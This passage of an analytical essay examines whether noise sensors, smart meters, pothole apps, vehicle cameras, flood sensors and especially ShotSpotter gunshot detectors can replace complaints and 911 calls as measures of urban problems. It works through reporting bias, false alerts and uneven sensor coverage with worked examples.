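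The researchers used 17 sensors and 11 months of complaints from within 100 meters of them. About half of the complaints concerned construction after hours, between 6 p.m. and 7 a.m. The sensors had recorded a possible violation for 94 percent of these. City inspectors observed no violation in 89 percent of the cases and issued no tickets in any. They took four to five days on average to respond, and the researchers saw on site visits that builders changed their behavior when inspectors appeared.

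An analyst who used violations as labels would treat all of these complaints as false, though the sensor data suggest that most were true. But Bello and colleagues don't report how often the same test finds a possible violation on nights without a complaint, which could be often in a noisy part of Manhattan. Some of the builders may also have had permits to work late. The 94 percent figure is good evidence that the inspectors' findings are a bad measure of noise, but weaker evidence that any particular complaint was true.

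The study started from complaints, so it can't show how much noise goes unreported. Researchers could use the same sensors to measure that by starting from loud events and looking for matching complaints. Street microphones would still miss a neighbor's television. They can also pick up speech, which raises a privacy problem that ultrasonic sensors don't. To train software that recognizes sources such as jackhammers, SONYC recorded ten-second clips at random times and encrypted them.

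New York now also uses noise cameras to ticket loud vehicles. Vital City's *Where New York calls 311 about noise* maps these tickets alongside complaints from 2025 and 2026. Only streets with a camera can produce tickets, so a street without tickets may be just as loud as one with them.

### Power cuts

Electric utilities traditionally learned about many local outages from customers' calls. Many smart meters store enough energy to send a short message when the supply fails, and they send another when it returns. The utility can then log the start and end of the outage even if everyone in the house is asleep or away.

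A utility that has replaced all its meters has a device at nearly every customer's address, so nobody has to choose which neighborhoods to measure. But a large storm can knock out the network that carries the meters' messages, and a missing message might then mean either a power cut or a broken radio link. Some apartment buildings have one meter for all the apartments, which won't register a fault that affects only one of them.

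Utilities' standard reliability statistics also depend on a threshold, since they usually count only interruptions longer than five minutes. That is sensible for comparing power companies, but a run of shorter cuts can matter to someone who depends on medical equipment at home.

### Potholes and trash

In 2012 Boston released Street Bump, an app that used a phone's motion sensor and GPS to record jolts while people drove. Several jolts at the same spot suggested a pothole, although a sunken manhole cover could cause them too. Drivers didn't have to report anything, but they needed a smartphone and the app. The researcher Kate Crawford pointed out in 2013 that poorer and older residents were less likely to own smartphones, so the city could end up sending repair crews to younger, richer neighborhoods. Boston's officials were aware of the problem.

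The app's data can partly correct for this because they include smooth trips. Suppose phones record 30 jolts over 100 trips at a pothole on one street, and 6 jolts over 10 trips at a pothole on another. The first street looks worse by number of jolts, but the second has a higher rate, 60 percent of trips compared with 30 percent. Complaint records have no equivalent of the smooth trips. But the correction can't help a street where nobody drives with the app, and it will underrate an old pothole that local drivers have learned to avoid.

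Cameras on street sweepers and garbage trucks don't require volunteers. These vehicles cover whole neighborhoods on a schedule, so their footage is closer to an inspection than to a set of complaints. Timing can still distort the labels. Bags on the sidewalk are legal on collection night but may be illegal dumping two days later, so a truck that always passes at collection time will produce many false alerts.

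There is less evidence about how accurately image models recognize such problems. *Towards General Urban Monitoring with Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 review of 32 papers on models that need few or no training examples, found that few of the papers had tested the models in real time. Methods that learned from a handful of examples transferred poorly to new settings, and the papers neglected the risk that somebody could identify people in the images. The choice of model can also matter a lot. In the flood study, 66 percent of the best model's flags were correct, compared with 15 percent for a smaller version of it on the same dashcam images. Newer models are probably better, but a city can't assume that a result for potholes applies to trash.

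### Choosing where to measure next

Franchi and colleagues also used their flood estimates to suggest 25 sites for new FloodNet sensors. They looked for the locations that would maximize

$$\sum_{c\in A} r_c,$$

where $A$ is the set of tracts that the sensors would cover. Finding the best combination is too slow, so they added one sensor at a time, always where it would cover the most additional risk. This shortcut is certain to achieve at least 63 percent of the best possible total. But they assumed that a sensor detects floods in every adjacent tract, whereas Mydlarz and colleagues emphasize that a flood can be specific to one block or street corner. A sensor may therefore cover much less than the calculation gives it credit for.

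For emergency warnings, a city should put sensors where it expects the worst floods. To train a model or estimate reporting rates, it also needs sensors at random locations, just as it needs random inspections.

The parts for one FloodNet sensor cost less than $200, but the city has put more than $6 million into the network, or roughly $15,000 for each of the 400 sensors. Much of that money must go to things like installation, maintenance and data processing. The sensors run on solar power and fit on ordinary sign posts, so the city could move a few of them to new random sites every year instead of buying one for every neighborhood.

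## Gunshot sensors compared with 911 calls

People often don't call 911 when they hear gunfire, so many police departments have installed microphones that detect it. Researchers have used the alerts to estimate how much gunfire goes unreported, and an analyst could train a model on them instead of on calls. Both uses depend on how often the alerts correspond to actual gunfire.

### How the microphones locate a shot

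More than 200 public agencies have adopted the leading system, ShotSpotter, which belongs to the company SoundThinking. It uses about 20 microphones per square mile, many of them on rooftops. A gunshot reaches the nearest microphone first, and software works out the location from the differences in arrival time. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances from the gun to two microphones, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the arrival times and $v$ is the speed of sound, then

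$$d_1-d_2=v\,(t_1-t_2).$$

The sensors locate a gunshot from the differences between the times its sound reaches each microphone, so the exact time of the shot isn't needed. Sound travels about 343 meters a second, so if one microphone picks up the bang half a second before another, the gun was about 170 meters closer to it. All the places on a map where that is true form a curve. A third microphone gives another curve, and the gun should be where the curves cross. Echoes can cause errors. If the sound bounces off a building and travels an extra 20 meters to one microphone, it arrives about 0.06 seconds late, which shifts the calculated location.

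Software then classifies the sound as gunfire or something else, such as fireworks. A SoundThinking employee listens to the recording, looks at the waveform and can overrule the software. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, this review should take less than a minute, and reviewers dismiss most of the sounds. If the reviewer decides a sound was gunfire, the police get an alert with the location and the number of shots. The company introduced this review in 2011. Before that, police departments had to check the sounds themselves, according to *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024).

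In a 2006 field test, ShotSpotter detected 99.6 percent of 234 gunshots. In an earlier test with blanks, it detected nearly 80 percent of the shots. These tests measure how many shots the system misses under test conditions, but not how many of its alerts are false.

### Detected shots and 911 calls in Washington

Carr and Doleac (2016), in *The geography, incidence, and underreporting of gun violence*, compared ShotSpotter's detections with police records in Washington, D.C. (January 2011 to June 2013) and Oakland, California (January 2008 to October 2013, except for seven months when sensor data were missing). They had 911 call data only for Washington.

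The analysis left out New Year's Eve, New Year's Day and the week of July 4. Those days accounted for 48 percent of the incidents detected in Washington, but about 10 percent of the 911 calls about gunfire. Many of these detections were probably fireworks, though some people do fire guns to celebrate.

For the remaining days, Carr and Doleac counted detections and calls in each hour, separately for the four Washington police districts with sensors. They then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

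$$C_{hp}=\alpha+\beta\,G_{hp}+\rho\,C_{h-24,p}+\text{controls}.$$

Here $C_{hp}$ is the number of calls in hour $h$ in district $p$, $G_{hp}$ is the number of detected gunfire incidents, and $C_{h-24,p}$ is the number of calls at the same hour the day before. The controls account for the district, hour of the day, month and year. The coefficient $\beta$ is the number of extra calls associated with each detected incident. The researchers ran the same regression for crimes in police records, using the whole city of Oakland as a single area.

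| Extra reports per detected incident | Washington | Oakland |
|---|---|---|
| 911 call about gunfire | 0.124 | – |
| Any 911 call | 0.220 | – |
| Recorded assault with a dangerous weapon | 0.023 | 0.064 |
| Recorded homicide | 0.005 | 0.010 |

The controls matter because gunfire and other crimes tend to happen at the same times of day. Without the controls, the figure for assaults in Oakland would be 0.103 instead of 0.064.

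Carr and Doleac conclude that only 12.4 percent of gunfire incidents in Washington lead to a 911 call about gunfire. But their model estimates the number of calls, not the share of incidents with a call, so if several neighbors call about the same shots, fewer than 12.4 percent of incidents led to a call. On the other hand, if someone fires at 9:58 and a neighbor calls at 10:01, the model puts the shot and the call in different hours and does not link them.

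Carr and Doleac also conclude that only 2.3 percent of gunfire incidents in Washington and 6.4 percent in Oakland lead to a recorded assault. Anyone who fires a gun to hurt or threaten someone commits an armed assault, and they think it highly unlikely that nearly all the other shots were harmless. Their view is reasonable, but some people do fire into the air, so 2.3 percent is not the reporting rate for armed assaults. Police also often have to estimate when an assault happened, and a wrong estimate can prevent it from being matched to a detected shot.

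### If some alerts are false

All these estimates treat every detection as gunfire. Let $g$ be the share of alerts that really are gunfire. If false alerts prompt no calls, the reporting rate for real gunfire in Washington is

$$r=\frac{0.124}{g}.$$

For a study that ShotSpotter funded, researchers asked employees of seven police departments what share of alerts was real. The answers, which were impressions rather than counts, ranged from 50 to 97 percent and averaged 67 percent. The reporting rate is 18.5 percent if $g$ is 0.67 and 24.8 percent if it is 0.5. Some people also call 911 about fireworks, and excluding those calls would lower these rates. If half of the alerts are false and people call 911 about 5 percent of the false ones, the reporting rate for real gunfire is 19.8 percent.

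Comparisons between neighborhoods are even less certain, because the share of alerts that are real gunfire may differ between them. Carr and Doleac found 9.3 calls per 100 detections in Washington's Third District and 18.0 in the Fifth, which suggests that people in the Fifth are about twice as likely to call. But if 50 percent of alerts were real in the Third District and 97 percent in the Fifth, residents of both would have reported about 18.6 percent of real gunfire. There is no evidence that the shares differed this much, but the calls and alerts alone can't rule it out.

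Looking only at alerts where police found evidence of gunfire reduces the problem. Piza and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Litch and Orrison that did this in two Virginia cities that used another company's sensors. *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025) gives the counts needed to calculate the same figures for Fayetteville, North Carolina.

| | All alerts with a 911 call | Confirmed alerts with a 911 call |
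|---|---|---|
| Hampton, Virginia | 18% | 39% |
| Newport News, Virginia | 24% | 43% |
| Fayetteville, North Carolina | 21% | 43% |

If officers are equally likely to find evidence of real gunfire whether or not anyone calls, the last column gives the reporting rate. That figure is probably too high, because callers can tell officers where to look. People are also more likely to call about a burst of gunfire, which leaves more evidence, than about a single shot. In Fayetteville, 31 percent of alerts for multiple shots had a 911 call, compared with 12 percent of alerts for a single shot. Most gunfire therefore seems to go unreported, but perhaps a smaller share than Carr and Doleac's headline figure suggests.

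### What officers find after an alert

Several cities have counted how often officers find evidence after an alert. In *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the Chicago Office of Inspector General searched dispatch records for evidence of a gun crime. New York and Fayetteville also count things such as witnesses and victims.

| | Alerts | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | 50,176 | 9% |
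| New York, June 2023 | 940 | 13% |
| Fayetteville, September 2023 to March 2025 | 975 | 33% |

Excluding alerts with no recorded outcome raises Chicago's figure to 11 percent. In the months New York's auditors sampled, 8 to 20 percent of alerts were confirmed. Gettleman and Kendall conclude that at most about 24 percent of Fayetteville's alerts can be linked to a confirmed shooting, but their counts show that this figure applies only to alerts without a 911 call. Officers confirmed 67 percent of the alerts with a call.

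An unconfirmed alert may still be a real gunshot. City Journal points out that revolvers don't eject shell casings, that shooters sometimes pick casings up and that officers may fail to find them. Of the 940 alerts in New York in June 2023, police classified only 47 as unfounded, for example because the noise came from firecrackers, and could not confirm another 771 either way. New York City Comptroller Brad Lander says in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) that the system sends officers to backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time. That figure counts every unconfirmed alert as false, but his office's audit did not establish that they all were.

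If $e$ is the chance that officers find evidence of real gunfire, and they never confirm a false alert, the share of alerts they confirm is

$$g\,e.$$

A confirmed share of 13 percent could mean that 13 percent of alerts are real and officers find evidence for all of them. It could also mean that 65 percent are real and officers find evidence for one in five of those. The confirmed share alone can't distinguish these cases, which is the same identification problem that arises with 911 calls.

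Among Fayetteville alerts without a 911 call, officers found casings after 23 percent of those for multiple shots and 11 percent of those for a single shot. This difference doesn't show whether the alerts were real. More shots leave more casings, so it would appear even if every alert were real. It would also appear if the system more easily mistakes a single bang for gunfire.

A fairer test compares what officers find after alerts with what they find after 911 calls, since callers make mistakes too. In Kansas City, Missouri, Piza and colleagues compared shots-fired incidents inside the sensor area with similar incidents outside it. The odds that police recorded an incident as unfounded were 18 percent higher inside the area. Kansas City police use "unfounded" to mean only that they found no evidence of gunfire, so the term is closer to New York's "unconfirmed" than to New York's "unfounded".

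In Fayetteville, police assigned an incident number to about 18 percent of alerts without a 911 call and to the same share of 911 calls without an alert. But only 1.5 percent of those alerts matched an offense in the city's public file of crimes against people, compared with 5.8 percent of the calls. The comparison is rough because the calls came from all over the city and the alerts came from three small zones.

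#### The company's reply

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that the Inspector General relied on incomplete data and examined how Chicago's police used the system, not how well it detects gunfire. According to Smart Cities Dive, the company also objected that New York's audit used the wrong metrics. The company is right that a confirmation rate does not measure accuracy.

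However, New York's own measure of performance is worse. The contract required a score of at least 90 percent on

$$\frac{\text{alerts}}{\text{alerts}+\text{missed shootings}}.$$

Every false alert raises this score. In Manhattan in 2022, the system issued 1,518 alerts. The microphones failed to detect 156 confirmed shootings, and the software or a reviewer wrongly dismissed another 57, so the score for the year was 88 percent. But all 213 missed shootings were confirmed, while most of the alerts probably were not. If 20 percent of the alerts were confirmed, the highest share in any month the auditors sampled, the system detected about 304 confirmed shootings and missed 213, a detection rate of 59 percent.

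ShotSpotter blamed the misses on noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem, and it moved and replaced some sensors. In the first half of 2023, the contract score was above 90 percent in every borough. The main concern for an analyst is that the sensors may have detected a smaller share of gunfire in Manhattan than in other boroughs. Alerts would then undercount gunfire there, much as 911 calls do in neighborhoods where people rarely call.

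Using only confirmed alerts as labels would remove many false alerts, but it would bring back some of the reporting bias. In New York, a 911 call about a shooting is enough to confirm an alert. In Fayetteville, alerts with a call were nearly three times as likely to be confirmed as alerts without one. A neighborhood where people rarely call would therefore have fewer confirmed alerts than one where people call often, even if both had the same amount of gunfire and equally good sensors.

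### Which neighborhoods call less

In *Heard Shots*, Huebner, Lentz and Schafer (2020) used gunshot sensor alerts in St. Louis to study who calls 911. They found that people were more likely to call when the gunfire killed someone, although only 12 incidents could be linked to a homicide. People in neighborhoods with more Black residents were less likely to call, even after the researchers accounted for disadvantage and violent crime.

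This can be true even though Black victims in the national victimization survey report a larger share of violent crimes to the police than white victims do. The survey covers victims, while most people who hear gunfire are bystanders. Someone who would call after being shot at may not call about shots down the street, especially if they hear them every week.

The St. Louis result also depends on whether false alerts are equally common everywhere. If one area has more fireworks or construction noise, its residents will appear to ignore more gunfire. Controlling for poverty and crime does not remove this problem.

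### Calls per shot as a measure of trust

The researchers who disputed the effect of police violence on Milwaukee's 911 calls had no measure of crime independent of police records, so they could not fully separate a loss of trust from a fall in crime. In *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence*, Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this by dividing the number of 911 calls by the number of gunshots that sensors detected. They used 12.1 million calls and 55,523 detected shots from 2020 in the 13 cities where calls fell after George Floyd's murder.

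The number of 911 calls per detected gunshot fell by about half after the murder in May and stayed low for the rest of the year. The drop occurred in both mostly white neighborhoods and mostly Black and Hispanic ones. Calls fell by nearly 25 percent in the weeks after the murder, while detected gunshots more than doubled.

The main difficulty is that the researchers counted all 911 calls to the police, not just those about gunfire. Most calls are about other things, such as burglaries or car crashes, and there is no reason to expect those to double when gunfire does. Suppose a city has 1,500 calls and 10 gunshots a week, and each shot prompts one call. If gunfire doubles and each shot still prompts one call, the city has 1,510 calls and 20 shots. Calls per shot fall from 150 to about 76, even though people are just as willing to report gunfire as before.

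Ang and colleagues used all 911 calls in their main ratio because cities classify calls so differently, but they also tried it with only calls about gunfire. Their regression implies that gunfire calls per detected shot fell by about a fifth over the first ten weeks, much less than the headline figure. Over those ten weeks and the ten before, there were on average 1.03 gunfire calls per detected shot, compared with Carr and Doleac's 0.124 for Washington. The two numbers differ partly because Ang and colleagues' ratio includes calls about shots that no sensor detected and about sounds that weren't shots. It is therefore not a reporting rate, and it can be greater than one even if most gunfire goes unreported.

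The evidence that the ratio measures trust is also weaker than it looks. Across 11 cities, there were fewer calls per shot where more people viewed the police unfavorably, but calls per resident were almost unrelated to these views. The pattern must therefore come almost entirely from differences in the number of shots. People had lower opinions of their police in cities with more detected gunfire, possibly because they blamed the police for the violence.

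Other checks support the researchers better. Fireworks were unusually common in the summer of 2020 and could have caused false alerts, but the ratio also fell by more than half when Ang and colleagues divided calls by the number of people shot, so false alerts can't be the whole explanation. This check doesn't solve the problem with counting all calls. The victimization survey gives more direct evidence of distrust. After the murder, the share of crimes that victims did not report because they doubted or distrusted the police rose by about 1.5 percentage points, from an average of roughly 8 percent. Some people probably stopped calling, but not enough to halve the reporting rate.

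### Where the sensors are

Cities usually install gunshot sensors where they already know of many shootings. New York began with precincts that had many confirmed shootings and many 911 calls about gunfire. An area where people rarely called was therefore less likely to get sensors, unless the police learned of its shootings in another way.

Many sensors are in neighborhoods with a large share of Black or Hispanic residents. *Gunshot Detection Technology Time Savings and Spatial Precision* (Piza, Hatten and colleagues, 2023) reports that the sensor area in Kansas City was 65 percent Black, compared with 28 percent for the whole city. City Journal argues that this reflects where gun violence is concentrated rather than bias, which may be a good reason to put sensors there. The alerts still aren't a fair sample of the city's gunfire, because the sensors covered about 1 percent of the city,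 and only 12.5 percent of its shots-fired calls came from that area.

Using alerts as labels replaces unequal reporting with unequal coverage, which can make a model worse. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 gunfire incidents a year, and residents report 25 of them in each. A model trained on 911 calls would underestimate gunfire but correctly rate the neighborhoods as equal. The city then installs sensors in one neighborhood. The sensors detect 90 incidents and send 60 false alerts. That neighborhood now has at least 150 records and the other still has 25, so a model trained on all the records would rate it as at least six times as dangerous.

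An experiment in Philadelphia, with another company's sensors, shows that this is realistic. Researchers chose 17 of 34 surveillance camera sites, partly at random, and added a gunshot sensor to each. Police responses to gunfire near those sites rose by 259 percent, but confirmed shootings did not increase significantly. A model trained on police responses would have predicted more gunfire near the sensors. Police would then patrol there more often, and any crimes they discovered would add to the area's records.

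Analysts can avoid the worst bias from uneven sensor coverage by treating gunfire in places without sensors as unknown instead of zero. They also need to know when each area got its sensors, because changes in the number of alerts partly reflect changes in the network. Chicago's coverage, for example, grew from about 3 square miles in 2012 to about 100 in 2018, and the city switched the whole system off in 2024. Finer corrections are harder because SoundThinking keeps the exact positions of its microphones secret, even from New York's police, so analysts can't check whether the system misses more shots on blocks farther from a microphone.

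#### Sensors can change the 911 record too

Piza and colleagues found that 911 calls about gunfire were 22 percent lower in Kansas City's sensor area than in a comparison area. In Fayetteville, these calls fell by 37 percent in the sensor zones and by 20 percent elsewhere. People may have stopped calling because they assumed the sensors would alert police. Less gunfire could also explain the lower numbers, but the Kansas City study found no drop in shootings.

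Part of the change may come from how police file the calls. Since 2017, Kansas City's dispatch software has automatically attached a 911 call to the matching ShotSpotter alert and labeled the incident as an alert. An analyst who selected only incidents labeled as shots-fired calls would miss the attached calls and might conclude that gunfire had declined. The safest approach is to keep calls and alerts as separate records and link those about the same shots.

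### Deaths, response times and contracts

Sensors might count gunfire accurately without preventing any deaths. They could also save lives despite many false alerts, by getting help to people who would otherwise bleed to death.

*Policy Evaluation Beyond Significance Testing*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper released in November 2026, examined more than 41,000 shooting victims in Chicago from 2010 to 2024. The researchers compared shootings on either side of the borders between police districts with and without gunshot sensors. Victims on the side with sensors were less likely to die, a difference that would amount to about 49 fewer deaths a year. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers calculated that a conclusive test would need about 87 years of data. Hecke (2026) describes the results in *Study*, an article for the news site CWB Chicago.

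They argue that the system may have been worth buying anyway. It cost Chicago about $9 million a year, and the federal government values preventing one death at $13.6 million. They estimate a 70 to 99.6 percent chance that the benefits exceeded the costs. The higher figure assumes that the sensors did not cause more shootings. Piza and colleagues found more shootings in Chicago's sensor areas than in comparable areas, though it is hard to see how microphones would cause them.

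Unequal reporting could also affect the death rate. Suppose that 20 of 100 known victims die, and sensors then lead police to 10 more people with minor wounds who would never have reported them. The death rate falls from 20 to about 18 percent, even though the same number of people died. A count of deaths would be less affected, because few killings go unrecorded.

Other studies have found faster responses but no clear effect on violence. In New York, officers arrived an average of 1 minute and 38 seconds sooner after a sensor alert than after a 911 call about outdoor gunfire. Piza and colleagues found that police in Kansas City collected more ballistic evidence in the area with sensors, but the sensors did not reduce shootings or help police solve more of them in either Kansas City or Chicago.

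Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract in September 2024. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that police afterward responded to the most urgent emergencies 4.2 minutes faster on average in areas that had lost their sensors. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* objects that a simple before-and-after comparison can't show that removing the sensors caused the improvement. The company is right about this, since staffing or the number of emergencies could also have changed.

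New York has kept the system. In February 2025, the Comptroller refused to register the contract's renewal because of procedural errors, not because of the audit. But by August 2025, Gettleman and Kendall listed both New York and Kansas City as having renewed. New York's original contract allowed renewal until December 2027.
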